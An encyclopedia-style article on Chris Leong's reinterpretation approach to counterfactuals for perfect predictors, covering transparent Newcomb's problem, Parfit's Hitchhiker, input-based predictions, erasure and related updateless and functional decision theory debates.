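# Chris Leong's reinterpretation approach to counterfactuals for perfect predictors

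## Why a perfect predictor can leave only one possible choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions. Most of its methods follow the same steps: list the available actions, work out what would happen if the agent took each one, and pick the one with the best result. A counterfactual is a description of what would happen if something were different, such as the agent's action. Chris Leong's reinterpretation approach concerns problems where these steps seem to fail because the problem description already rules out every action but one. Leong developed the approach on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, mainly in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (August 2018), *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (January 2019) and a short *Reference Post* (February 2020), and kept returning to the subject until 2022.

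The trouble usually comes from a perfect predictor, often called Omega, a being or machine that is never wrong about what the agent will do. Some readers object that physics or free will rules this out. One answer, from the Alignment Forum's *Perfect Predictor* page, is to picture the agent as a computer program and the predictor as someone who has its source code and knows what input it will receive. A machine error or a hacker could still make the prediction wrong, but the abstraction is close enough to be useful.

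### The agent who sees the million

Transparent Newcomb's problem is a variant of a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent enters a room with two boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other is transparent and contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the transparent one ("one-boxing"). Before the agent came in, a perfect predictor worked out what the agent would do if it saw the million. If the predictor expected one-boxing, it put the million in the box; otherwise it left the box empty. The agent now sees the million. Should it take one box or both?

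Taking both boxes looks like a free $1,000. But the description already settles what the agent will do:

1. The million is in the box, so the predictor predicted that the agent would take one box on seeing it.
2. The predictor is never wrong, so on seeing the million the agent will do what the predictor predicted.
3. The agent does see the million.
4. Therefore the agent will take one box.

In *Open Box Newcomb's Problem*, Leong makes the same point by listing three assumptions that cannot all hold for a two-boxer: the agent sees the million, the million is there only if the predictor expects the agent to one-box in that situation, and the predictor is perfect.

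The agent is left with only one possible choice because the predictor is perfect and the box is transparent. In the original Newcomb's problem the second box is opaque, and two complete histories fit the description. Either the agent takes one box and the second box is full, or the agent takes both and it is empty. Leong notes that this case needs no reinterpretation, since comparing the two histories shows that one-boxers end up richer. If the box is transparent but the predictor is right only 99 percent of the time, the description still allows an agent to see the million and take both boxes, though this will seldom happen.

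Supposing that the agent takes both boxes gives no definite payoff to compare with the $1 million for one-boxing, because the supposition contradicts the description. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement, a rule called the principle of explosion. The description implies that the agent takes only one box, so it also implies that either the agent takes only one box or the agent wins a billion dollars. If we then suppose that the agent does not take only one box, it follows that the agent wins a billion dollars. The same steps prove that the agent wins nothing. Leong raised this difficulty in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* about Parfit's Hitchhiker, a related puzzle in which a driver rescues only people who will pay afterwards.

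Everyday counterfactuals avoid the problem because people who use them drop some of the facts without saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of an unstruck match: "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." Anyone who accepts that sentence still assumes there is oxygen in the room but drops the fact that the match stayed unlit. The philosopher Nelson Goodman observed in 1947 that it is hard to say which facts to keep without circular reasoning. People easily agree on which to keep for the match but not for the transparent box, where the choice of facts changes the payoff. Two-boxing pays $1,001,000 if the imagined predictor may err and $1,000 if the imagined box may be empty.

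In the comments on *Open Box Newcomb's Problem*, the forum member cousin_it disputed that the literal problem leaves only one action, and wrote a small program to show that two-boxing is a consistent outcome. The predictor can simulate a two-boxer, show the simulation a full box and see what happens. Leong replied that in the usual wording the agent itself sees the full box, and no simulated copy is mentioned. The program does give the two-boxer a consistent history, but if the predictor is perfect, the real box in that history is empty. Leong did not object to reading the problem this way, only to "glossing it over". On that view, cousin_it had already changed the problem slightly and needed to justify the change.

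Other conditions besides a perfect predictor can leave an agent with only one possible choice. If the world is deterministic and a description specifies every atom of the agent and its environment, the agent can make only one decision. Much less information can have the same effect. Leong points out that if we know an agent maximises utility (a number measuring how much it values each outcome), we also know its choice unless two options tie for best. This is one cause of the five-and-ten problem, a puzzle about agents that reason about their own code. Leong calls any problem with only one available action a trivial decision problem.

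Pruss, a philosopher writing outside these forums, had made a similar point some years earlier in *Causal decision theory and determinism* (2010). Pruss imagined an observer, Fred, who knows everything causally upstream of your choice, and asked which choice would be better news to Fred. In a deterministic world Fred already knows what you will choose, so at least one of the two values you are trying to compare is undefined. Pruss concluded that an agent who is sure of determinism cannot consistently deliberate. Leong draws the milder conclusion that the agent can deliberate, but that the question of what it should do must be interpreted differently.

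### How decision theories supply the missing alternatives

The established decision theories all have some way of describing actions that the agent will not take. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare three of them through one formula for the expected utility of an action *a*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) · U(*o*)

Here *x* is what the agent has observed, U(*o*) is the utility of an outcome *o*, and P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) is the probability of that outcome in a hypothetical scenario where the agent does *a*. The sum runs over all possible outcomes. The theories use the same sum but differ in how they construct the hypothetical scenario that the arrow represents.

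Evidential decision theory builds the scenario for an action *a* by conditioning on it. The agent asks what it would expect if it learned that it had done *a*. An action with probability zero gets no scenario, because conditioning on it is undefined. An agent that is certain that the box is full and the predictor is perfect can therefore consider only one-boxing.

Causal decision theory evaluates an alternative by changing the action and its effects while leaving the rest of the world as it was. The prediction was made earlier, so if a one-boxer had taken both boxes, the million would still be there, and the payoff would be $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. In that alternative, a perfect predictor has made a mistake, and Yudkowsky and Soares regard the use of such alternatives as the theory's basic flaw.

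Functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. To imagine deciding differently, the agent changes that function's output everywhere it is computed, including in the predictor's model of the agent. When the agent imagines taking both boxes, it therefore imagines that one of them is empty and that it gets only $1,000. So it takes one box, even when it can see the million.

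A change in the agent's choice carries over to the predictor through subjunctive dependence, the link between two processes that carry out the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but both will display 7,336, and it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different sum while the other stays the same. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours have no such link, because the other would still be pink if the buyer of one had picked green. A choice and an accurate prediction of it are linked in the same way as the two sums.

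This way of building scenarios can require supposing something logically impossible. As *My intuitions on counterlogical reasoning* explains, the output of a deterministic agent's decision algorithm on a given problem is a mathematical fact. If the function returns "one-box" on this input, there is no possible world in which it returns "two-box". Asking what would follow if it did requires a logical counterfactual, one whose supposition contradicts a logical fact. Functional decision theory needs these because it varies the function's output and not just the agent's bodily movement. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists and call this their theory's main drawback relative to causal decision theory. They still consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", since mathematicians reason comfortably about statements such as "the twin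 prime conjecture is false" without knowing whether they are contradictory. That comparison fits an agent that does not yet know its own output better than one that can infer its output from a transparent box in four short steps.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed the paper for a journal, makes the point more forcefully in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He observes that if the supposition is mathematically false, anything follows from it. For example, if the theory had recommended two-boxing, the second box would be empty, and it would also contain a million and a round square. An agent that makes the supposition presumably also stays certain of elementary arithmetic, some of which entails that the supposition is false, so its degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability. Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could instead suppose "I am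 the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is true of some possible agents and false of others.

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered and rejected a related solution, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They argued that because the predictor models the agent's real function, the agent must also imagine every predictor responding as if that function behaved differently, which brings back the impossible supposition. Their objection has force if the agent's real function remains in the imagined world. It has much less force against the direction Leong takes, where the imagined world contains a different agent from the start and a predictor that has examined that agent.

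### Two readings of "What should the agent do?"

Leong's *Reference Post* sorts the possible responses to a trivial decision problem. Someone who adopts the Triviality Perspective takes the question of what the agent should do literally, and answers that it should take the only action it can. In transparent Newcomb's problem that action is one-boxing, but Leong calls this answer boring and says it gives little insight into decision theory. It does not even count in favour of one-boxing. Suppose a perfect predictor gives blue tickets only to people who will tear up a $100 bill. On the Triviality Perspective, anyone holding a blue ticket should tear up the bill, because that is the only thing they can do. Leong suggests that evidential decision theory arguably takes this perspective, since it treats the agent's choice as one more fact in the problem statement.

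On the Counterfactual Perspective, the question concerns a set of worlds, one for each action, that are not part of the original problem. The problem is trivial until someone adds these worlds. Causal and functional decision theory each specify how to add them, and so does erasure, Leong's own method of removing a piece of information from the problem.

Leong sees no need to choose between the Triviality Perspective and the Counterfactual Perspective. Both can be used to look at the same situation, as long as they are not mixed. The *Reference Post* calls this the Dual Perspective. For example, a fatalist student with a crucial exam in a week can study or go to the beach. The student goes to the beach, reasoning that the result was settled at the start of time and that nothing can change it. This mixes the fixed result of the Triviality Perspective with the open choice of the Counterfactual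 Perspective. Under the Triviality Perspective, there is only one result, but there is also only one thing the student will do that week. Under the Counterfactual Perspective, the student can study or not, but then there are several possible results as well.

The student's case alone does not show that causal decision theorists make the same mistake. Two-boxers who say "the million is there whatever I do" seem to make it, because they hold the prediction fixed while leaving the choice open, and Leong does accuse causal decision theorists of believing that they can change their decision without changing the prediction. But causal decision theorists also reject the fatalist's argument, because studying causes people to pass exams. That reason does not apply to the boxes, since taking one box does not cause the million to be there. The Dual Perspective lets us talk about alternatives in a determined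 world, but it does not settle which ones to use, which is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.

When the literal problem allows only one action, Leong first reinterprets it, replacing it with a close variant that allows several consistent actions. The next step is to describe a complete and consistent world for each action, in which the agent really would act that way and the predictor has correctly foreseen it. The last step is to compare what the agents in those worlds receive. No step requires reasoning from a contradiction, because the variant removes the impossible supposition. In *Open Box Newcomb's Problem*, Leong also recommends asking whether the agent made the best choice, instead of what choice it should make.

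## What a perfect predictor predicts about an impossible situation

In transparent Newcomb's problem, the predictor must predict what an agent would do on seeing the million, even if the agent is a two-boxer who can never see it. A consistent world for the two-boxer must therefore include a correct prediction about something that cannot happen. Leong addressed this difficulty in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, using Parfit's Hitchhiker.

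A hitchhiker is dying in the desert with no cash. A driver stops, but will give a lift only to someone who will pay after reaching town. In the version in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver asks whether the hitchhiker can honestly promise $1,000 from a cash machine. A selfish hitchhiker may realise that they will have no reason to pay once in town. They answer "Yes" anyway, and the driver sees through the lie and drives off.

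Most LessWrong readers agree that the hitchhiker ought to pay. Leong noticed that this answer is hard to state formally if the driver is never wrong. Showing that paying is better requires comparing a hitchhiker that pays with one that never does. The driver leaves the second hitchhiker behind because that hitchhiker would not pay in town. But the second hitchhiker can never be in town, and supposing that it is contradicts the description of the driver. It is therefore unclear what the driver predicted.

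One commenter on the post thought the difficulty would disappear if we asked which world agents discover themselves to be in, instead of how they change the world. On this view, no possible world contains a hitchhiker who gets the lift and keeps the money, and a hitchhiker still in the desert learns that they are the kind of person who tries to trick the driver and fails. Leong replied that this still does not define what the driver predicts about someone who always refuses to pay.

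### Two answers that Leong rejects

One way to avoid this problem is to assume that the driver sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the driver draws a random number from 1 to 10,000, picks up any hitchhiker if the number is 1, and otherwise judges perfectly. A hitchhiker that never pays then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching town. Even if the driver draws a different number, we can easily imagine a draw of 1, so it makes sense to ask what this hitchhiker would do in town.

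In Leong's version of the puzzle, ending up in the desert has a utility of −1,000,000 and paying the driver has a utility of −50. A hitchhiker who never pays has an expected utility of 0.9999 × (−1,000,000) = −999,900, while one who always pays gets −50. Refusing would be the better policy only if the driver picked up more than 99.995 percent of the people who refuse, so the exact error rate hardly matters.

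Leong objects that an agent may reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from an almost perfect one. For example, a hitchhiker might pay drivers who predict perfectly but refuse to pay fallible ones. A driver who predicts perfectly would give this hitchhiker a lift. If we model that driver as having a tiny error rate, we wrongly conclude that the driver would refuse, because the hitchhiker would not pay a fallible driver.

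The other answer keeps the driver perfect but has the driver predict whether it is logically coherent for this hitchhiker to be in town. Since the driver takes only people who will pay, the hitchhiker is certain to pay if being in town is coherent. Leong objects that nobody has explained what about a hitchhiker makes being in town incoherent. A commitment to refuse to pay in town cannot be the explanation, because this hitchhiker cannot be in town, and it is unclear what a commitment about an impossible situation means. A commitment to make the situation impossible doesn't explain it either, because anyone who is in a situation is in a possible one.

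Impossible situations also cannot be told apart logically, because the principle of explosion makes all contradictory situations equivalent. Leong added in the comments that an agent responding directly to such situations could have only one response to all of them, even in different problems. For example, it could not refuse to pay in town in one impossible situation and take only one box in front of the million in another.

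### Predicting the response to an input

Leong's solution is to separate a situation from the information an agent receives in it. A hitchhiker that never pays cannot be in town. But we can still ask how its decision procedure would respond to the information that it is in town, and the driver predicts this response.

The formal version begins with "world models with holes", each of which lists the facts about a world but leaves out how the hitchhiker makes decisions. Leong pairs each model with the sequence of observations that the hitchhiker would make in that world. The problem statement is one of these observations, as if an oracle had told the hitchhiker the rules.

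| World model | Facts | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | Time 0, in the desert, utility 0 | o1: the problem statement, then the desert at time 0 |
| w2 | Time 1, in town; the driver predicted payment; the utility depends on what the hitchhiker does | o2: the same as o1, then the town at time 1 |
| w3 | Time 1, still in the desert; the driver predicted refusal; utility −1,000,000 | o3: the same as o1, then the desert at time 1 |

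A "fact-derivation algorithm", *f*, turns each sequence of observations into a numerical label, so *f*(o1) = 1, *f*(o2) = 2 and *f*(o3) = 3. Another function, *m*, turns a label back into a world model, so *m*(2) = w2. The hitchhiker's decision algorithm receives only the label. If the hitchhiker never pays, no coherent world corresponds to label 2, but 2 is still an ordinary number, so the algorithm can return an action for it.

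Observations *o* can be consistent with one decision algorithm, d0, but inconsistent with another, d1. The world *m*(*f*(*o*)) is then consistent for an agent that runs d0. Leong defines what d1 would do in that world as d1(*f*(*o*)), the output of d1 when it receives the label. A perfect predictor is one that always predicts this output correctly.

The driver can now assess both kinds of hitchhiker by finding their output for label 2, which stands for being in town:

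- Always Pay returns "Pay". The driver takes it to town, it pays, and its utility is −50.
- Never Pay returns "Don't Pay". The driver leaves it in the desert, and its utility is −1,000,000.

Both histories are consistent, and the driver is right in both. Always Pay does better by 999,950. With the 1-in-10,000 driver, its lead was 999,850, because Never Pay occasionally got a free ride. Leong's definition gives the same ranking without requiring the driver to make mistakes. It also handles the hitchhiker that pays only perfect drivers. The problem statement is part of o2, so the input already includes the fact that this driver is perfect.

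A commitment to refuse to pay in town also has a clear meaning now, because it describes how a program responds to a particular input. If Never Pay received o2, it would conclude that something impossible had happened. Leong points out that the program's model of the world might be wrong, so the input need not be impossible.

The definition needs care when several sequences of observations lead to the same world model. A hitchhiker might pay if it arrives by day and refuse if it arrives at night, even though the time of arrival doesn't affect the payoffs. Leong proposes including such details in the world model, because they can affect what the driver should predict.

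### What updateless decision theory already contained

After publishing the post, Leong reread a description of updateless decision theory (UDT) and added a note that UDT already used a very similar technique. UDT, proposed by Wei Dai, tells an agent to choose the best overall plan for responding to every possible input, and then to follow that plan whatever it observes. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, its purpose is to keep an agent's desires consistent over time, a property called dynamic consistency.

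McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for a later version, UDT1.1. With *g* for a mapping from inputs to outputs, it is:

EU(*g*) = Σ M(*g*, *E*) · U(*E*)

Here *E* is a possible history of the world, U(*E*) is its utility, and M(*g*, *E*) is the probability that the theory's "mathematical intuition" assigns to that history if the agent implements *g*. The agent finds the mapping with the highest total before it considers any input, and then looks up its response. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the total is −50 for a mapping from "town" to paying and −1,000,000 for a mapping from "town" to refusing, so the agent adopts the first mapping and pays when it gets to town.

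The refusing mapping has an entry for "town" even though no agent with that mapping ever arrives. Leong concluded that the post's main contribution was to examine this rarely discussed part of UDT. The two approaches still differ technically, because UDT's mathematical intuition gives a probability distribution over histories, whereas *f* leads to a single world model and only for consistent situations. Leong also credited cousin_it with discussing the problem many years earlier. Cousin_it had pointed out that inconsistent situations can lead to spurious counterfactuals, which are conclusions about what would happen that an agent can prove only because it has assumed something false.

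In a follow-up post, *A Short Note on UDT*, Leong calls a situation "conditionally consistent" if some agents can be in it and others cannot. Those that can are compatible with it, and the rest are incompatible. A compatible agent responds to the input as it would act in the situation, so the new definition changes nothing. An incompatible agent's response explains why the agent is never in the situation. The agent must respond to the input in some way, even if it only crashes or does nothing.

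A commenter objected that treating observations only as an index for looking up a response discards the information they give the agent about the world. Leong answered that they serve as an index only for incompatible agents, and that the index is not arbitrary. Any compatible agent that receives o2 will correctly conclude that it is in town, so o2 still represents being in town when we give it to Never Pay. This is why the formal definition needs d0 as well as d1.

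It also shows why the method is hard to extend to other impossible suppositions. Leong hoped to apply it eventually to questions such as "What if the 1000th digit of Pi were even?", but admitted that it offers few hints about how to solve them in general. We can give an agent the input "this digit is even" and record its response. But if the digit is odd, no agent is compatible with that situation, whatever it decides, so there is no d0 from which to work out what a world matching the input would be like. *A Short Note on UDT* mentions another limit. If only agents with a particular source code can enter a situation, their responses to inputs do not explain which agents enter it, and UDT is not designed for such problems.

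### Cutting the agent out of the world

A commenter on the August 2018 post suggested a different way to avoid the contradiction. The agent first finds every instance of itself in the world, including any model of it in a predictor's head, and removes them, leaving holes. It then fills all the holes with the same action, or the same strategy, and sees what follows. No contradiction can arise, because the world no longer contains an agent whose program would have done something else. A perfect predictor causes no special trouble on this view, because its model of the agent is just another instance to replace.

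For the hitchhiker, there is one hole in town and another in the driver's prediction. If we put "pay" in both, the hitchhiker gets a lift, and if we put "refuse" in both, it stays in the desert. Leong accepted that this gives the right answer but doubted the reasoning, because it is unclear what kind of real hitchhiker corresponds to "refuse" in both places. Such a hitchhiker never has the chance to refuse in town, so we still need to know what property of it makes the driver leave. The input-based definition identifies this property as the hitchhiker's response to the information that it has arrived.

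The commenter saw a different weakness, in the search for instances of the agent. If an agent will answer "No", its program is equivalent to the answer "No", and in principle the search could count a piece of paper with "No" written on it as another instance of the agent. To imagine answering "Yes", the agent would have to change every "No" in the world. The commenter conceded that the proposal therefore does not solve the problem of logical counterfactuals, though it makes the alternatives easy to evaluate once someone has found the right holes.

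The same commenter returned to the puzzle under *A Short Note on UDT* and suggested that, unlike Leong, most people treat the desert and the town as separate scenes. An agent can then be in town and remember that the driver predicted it would refuse and left it behind. This situation is impossible, but the commenter thought it "real enough" to locate the agent in it and ask what depends on its choice. The commenter thought that replacing such situations with observations is easier to describe but harder to use in unexpected examples.

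Leong replied that an agent that always refuses could work out that its memory was impossible. To go on reasoning, it might need a paraconsistent logic, one in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Not every agent can use such a logic, and there are probably several. Every real agent responds to inputs, so Leong thought it simpler to start with inputs. This is a good reason for a driver who has to judge all kinds of hitchhikers to ask how they respond to inputs, but it does not show that every impossible situation has an input that represents it.

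### Does a refusal make the situation impossible?

Abram Demski, another writer on agent foundations, pressed that last point in the comments on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, asking what Leong thought of the motto that decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent. Leong answered that an agent can make its current situation inconsistent only "analogically", since any situation an agent is in must be consistent. But someone can literally write a program whose response to an input keeps the program out of the situation that the input represents.

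Demski thought that agents literally do make situations inconsistent, and gave an example. Omega cooks you a dinner, choosing only from meals that it predicts you will eat. You should refuse any meal you dislike, even though you know, once it is in front of you, that you must eat it. If your decision procedure would reject pudding, then it is literally true that you would not eat pudding, and for that reason Omega never serves it. (Demski added that the problem also has to specify what happens if you would refuse everything. Omega could serve nothing.)

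Leong and Demski can agree on what to do at this dinner. In Leong's terms, Omega predicts your response to an input that represents pudding, and a person who would refuse the pudding gets a better meal or no meal. Leong insisted on the precise description that we are rating an agent on whether it can be put into a situation, not on what it does there. Demski thought this was almost the same as the motto, apart from the wording.

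The more serious disagreement is over the word "input". Demski called the notion problematic because your own reasoning can be what accurately predicts your action. Under the chicken rule, for example, an agent does the opposite if it ever proves what it will do. An agent with a sound proof system never finds such a proof, yet what it would do if it found one affects how it reasons. Here the impossible situation is a state of the agent's own mind, so there is no outside message for it to respond to.

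Leong acknowledged "something of a tension" between the two posts. The 2019 post allows only decisions that are consistent with the problem, while the 2018 post describes something like acting to make one's own situation inconsistent. Leong reconciled them by combining the input-based definition with erasure. In many problems, once we erase the right information, a mapping from inputs to outputs captures everything relevant about the agent. The 2019 post had already done this for transparent Newcomb's problem. After erasing the fact that the box is full, Leong still had to define what the predictor expects a two-boxer to do on seeing the million, and defined it by the agent's response to an input.

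This works for the dinner and the hitchhiker, where only the agent's responses matter. It is less convincing for an agent that predicts itself, because two programs can give the same output for every input and still differ in what they can prove about their own behaviour. A description that lists only their responses omits that difference.

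## Building consistent alternatives by erasing or relaxing an assumption

Once we define a prediction by the agent's response to an input, we know what a perfect predictor expects from a two-boxer. But a two-boxer is still inconsistent with the description of transparent Newcomb's problem, which says that the box is full. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong resolves this inconsistency by removing an assumption from the description.

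### Changing the decision or changing the agent

Leong distinguishes two ways of imagining that someone acts differently. A raw counterfactual is a consistent alternative world. To make one, we take a causal model of the actual world and replace parts of it until the whole model could have been true from beginning to end. A decision counterfactual, which is the kind causal decision theory uses, changes only the decision and leaves the past as it was.

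In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect (betray the other). Suppose you defect. In the decision counterfactual, you remain the kind of person who defects until the moment of choice, when you "magically cooperate". In the raw counterfactual, you were a cooperator all along, and anyone who had studied you beforehand would have found that.

Philosophers face the same choice when they ask what would have happened in a deterministic world if you had acted differently. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* describes two intuitions that seem incompatible: no law of nature would have been broken, and the universe would have started out the same. A decision counterfactual gives up the first intuition, and a raw counterfactual gives up the second. Gallow argued in 2023 that we can keep both, but the post's author is not convinced.

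Decision counterfactuals usually cause no problems. If you wonder whether an umbrella would have kept you dry, it hardly matters what earlier brain state would have made you take one. Leong regards decision counterfactuals as useful approximations of raw ones, because reconstructing a whole alternative past takes a lot of work and in practice we lack the data.

The approximation fails when the payoff depends on the part of the past that we left unchanged. If a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem had taken both boxes instead, their earlier self, which the predictor examined, would have been different, and so would the prediction and the contents of the box. The decision counterfactual wrongly leaves the million in place. The choice doesn't have to affect the past, because we are comparing two complete histories. Leong therefore suggests saying "shift counterfactuals" instead of "change a decision"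 where precision matters.

### Replacing the agent's function

Suppose an agent's decision procedure is a function *f*, and that *f*(*x*) = *a* for its input *x*. In functional decision theory, evaluating a different action *b* means supposing that *f*(*x*) = *b*, which contradicts *f*(*x*) = *a*. Leong proposes finding a different function, *f*′, for which *f*′(*x*) = *b*, and substituting it for *f* in every process that subjunctively depends on the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, suppose *f* returns "one-box" and *f*′ returns "two-box". In the alternative world, the agent runs *f*′, the predictor has examined *f*′, and the opaque box is empty. This is consistent because *f*(*x*) = *a* and *f*′(*x*) = *b* are both true.

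The difficulty is choosing *f*′. Leong requires it to have "certain as of yet unstated similarities" to *f*, and the post never states them. Countless functions return *b* on input *x*. One might take both boxes and otherwise behave exactly like *f*, while another might take both boxes and then burn the money. The formula does not give a definite payoff until someone specifies which function to use.

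With erasure, we find the candidates by forgetting the information that makes the agent's choice certain and then considering every agent that fits what is left. The alternatives therefore depend on what we know, or pretend to know. Leong had already argued for such a dependence with the Co-operation Game, in which two people each choose A or B. A predictor knows that each will choose A if told that the other will choose A, and also if told that the other will make the same choice. Someone who hears "the other will choose A" treats the other's choice as fixed, while someone who hears "the other will choose the same as you" treats it as varying with their own. If each person hears a different fact, only one of them sees a link between the choices.

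People's actual knowledge leaves them several options in the Co-operation Game but only one in transparent Newcomb's problem, so for the latter Leong defines the alternatives relative to an imagined state of knowledge with some information removed. The forum member Shminux had similarly proposed that logical counterfactuals come from a low-resolution picture of the agent. Leong removes only specific information that makes no difference to the outcome, rather than blurring the whole picture.

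### External and reflective problems

Either an outside observer or the agent itself erases the assumption, depending on whose problem it is. In what Leong calls an external problem, an observer outside the situation compares agents and asks, "What decision maximises utility?" The agents may have other goals. In a reflective problem, an agent that fully knows its own source code considers its own decisions. If it is a utility maximiser, its question becomes "What decision maximises utility for a utility maximiser?" It can then consider only agents that are utility maximisers, which often leaves only one action.

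Leong returned to the distinction in *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* (March 2020). An agent that knows which decision theory it follows can use the theory to evaluate its options, but the theory is also evidence about what the agent will do. An outside observer can use the theory just for evaluation. For example, an updateless agent always takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so it makes little sense to ask how much that agent would have won by taking both. But an observer can use updateless decision theory to compare one-boxers with two-boxers, whatever theories those agents follow. A commenter pointed out that an agent whose code makes it two-box could never have one-boxed either, and Leong agreed.

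Leong works mainly on external problems because they seem easier to understand first. In these problems the observer forgets, while the agent in front of the box can remember what it sees.

### Four policies for the transparent box

To apply erasure to transparent Newcomb's problem, Leong removes all information about what the agent will decide. This includes what the agent sees in the box, because seeing the million reveals the decision. We then compare agents at the end of the problem, whatever they saw. Leong concludes that the reward depends only on whether an agent takes one box or both. One-boxers get $1 million and two-boxers get $1,000.

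This is slightly too quick, because an agent can respond differently to a full box and an empty one. There are four possible policies:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | What the agent finds | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take one box | A full box | $1,000,000 |
| Take one box | Take both | A full box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | An empty box | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | An empty box | $1,000 |

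If an agent would take both boxes on seeing the million, but only the transparent box on seeing it empty, it ends up taking one box and getting nothing. So the final action does not determine the reward. Leong's verdict still holds, because every policy of taking only the transparent box when it is full pays $1 million, and no other policy pays more than $1,000.

This contrary agent is also the reason the predictor's rule concerns only the response to a full box. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out that Omega cannot promise every possible agent that it will fill the box if and only if the agent ends up one-boxing. The contrary agent takes both boxes if Omega fills the box and only one if Omega leaves it empty, so either choice would break the promise. Under the usual rule, Omega correctly predicts that this agent would take both boxes on seeing the million, and leaves the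 box empty.

### When a later choice changes the answer

Sometimes we cannot afford to forget so much. In a harder case from the same post, an agent that takes one box then chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, while an agent that takes both chooses between $0 and $10 million. (We can assume that any agent that finds the transparent box empty takes both.) The totals are:

| Choice of boxes | With the worse later choice | With the better later choice |
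|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $10,001,000 |

If we erase everything about how the agent decides, neither choice of boxes has a definite payoff. If we keep the information that the agent maximises utility, we know that it will make the better later choice, but we also know which boxes it will choose, so the problem is trivial again.

Leong solves this by "collapsing" the decisions into one choice of policy. Each policy specifies whether to take one box or both and what to choose afterwards in each case, so it has a definite payoff. The best one-boxing policy pays $1,002,000 and the best two-boxing policy pays $10,001,000, so the agent should take both boxes and then the $10 million. We can now drop the assumption that the agent maximises utility, because each policy already includes the later choices.

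The example also shows how much the comparison depends on the missing definition of similarity. Suppose *f* takes one box and then $2,000. Compared with an *f*′ that takes both boxes and then $0, one-boxing seems better by $1,001,000. If *f*′ takes both boxes and then the $10 million, one-boxing is worse by $8,999,000.

A commenter asked how forgetting differed from updateless decision theory, which already chooses whole policies. Leong answered that updateless decision theory needs a decision tree and a way to find the subjunctive links between choices. Forgetting is meant to help find those links, and the result should fit into the updateless theory. The commenter also doubted that anyone could decide what to forget without analysing each problem by hand, from a viewpoint the agent lacks. Leong had not spent much time on this, but would be pleased even with a method limited to hand analysis,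 because it would make the assumptions behind current intuitions explicit and open to criticism.

Leong first suggests using erasure where the reward depends only on an agent's actual or predicted outputs. This excludes a problem that rewards agents for choosing an option because it comes first in the alphabet and punishes all others, including those that choose the same option for another reason. But Leong thinks some problems outside this class are also fair. Suppose the reward depends on whether a program outputs A or B and on whether it runs for a short or a long time. A program that can quickly work out the reward for each of the four combinations can stop at once or keep running, whichever earns more. The problem is less fair if checking the calculation, or carrying code for other problems, makes the program too slow to qualify as short.

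### From erasing to relaxing

Ten months later, Leong had become uneasy about asking an agent to forget that it had seen a full box. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* (28 November 2019), cited earlier as *Open Box Newcomb's Problem*, weakens the statement "I see a full box" rather than deleting it. The statement becomes "I see a full box, or the predictor simulates me seeing one". Two kinds of history fit this weaker statement. Either the agent really sees the million and takes one box, or only its simulation sees the million and the real agent finds an empty box.

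Weakening the statement instead of deleting it makes almost no logical difference. If we already know that the predictor simulates every agent in front of a full box, the weaker statement is true of everyone, and we might as well have deleted the original. Leong prefers the weaker statement because it makes it easier to argue that we are still discussing the same problem. The question changes from "What should I erase?" to "What assumption should I erase or relax?"

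One weakness of the new wording is that it mentions a simulation. In January, Leong had pointed out that Omega might predict a choice by high-level reasoning, without fully simulating the agent. For such a predictor, we would have to relax the assumption to something like "I see a full box, or the predictor works out how I would respond to one". This version is less vivid, and it relies on the account of predictions from inputs.

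Leong also disagreed that the simulated agent is literally you, since a predictor may need to copy only the parts of your mind that make decisions. In the comments, Leong compared a simulation to a forged autograph, which is still a forgery even if it matches the real signature atom for atom. A commenter objected that there is no sharp line between a person and a simulation, since we could replace a brain with software one neuron at a time. The commenter also argued that decision theory cannot have separate rules for people and simulations. Leong accepted that the boundary might be fuzzy and objected only to assuming from the start that every simulation of you is you. The payoffs in the table are the same whether or not the simulation is you.

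### Does a working program settle the interpretation?

Cousin_it challenged the whole approach with a Haskell program in which the predictor shows a full box to a simulated two-boxer. Cousin_it asked which part of the program Leong disagreed with, since the code contained all the premises.

Leong agreed with the reinterpretation and did not claim that the program was wrong, but wanted to explain why the reinterpretation was legitimate. A valid proof can have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false, so someone who formalises an informal problem must also justify the formalisation. The program cannot justify adding a simulated agent, because cousin_it had to make that change before writing the code.

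Cousin_it then withdrew the objection, saying, "There's no disagreement, you're trying to justify the approach that people are already using." This is a fair description of what Leong was doing. On this problem, the method gives the same answer that functional and updateless decision theorists already gave, so its value depends on how good the justification is.

### Are the alternatives a matter of convention?

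Two days after the revision, Leong argued in *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention* that readers rely on shared habits of language to decide which statements hold in every alternative and which describe only the actual world. Small changes of wording can affect this:

- "Omega is a perfect predictor" suggests that Omega is right whatever you choose. "You find out from an infallible source that Omega will predict your choice correctly" might be true only of the choice you actually make.
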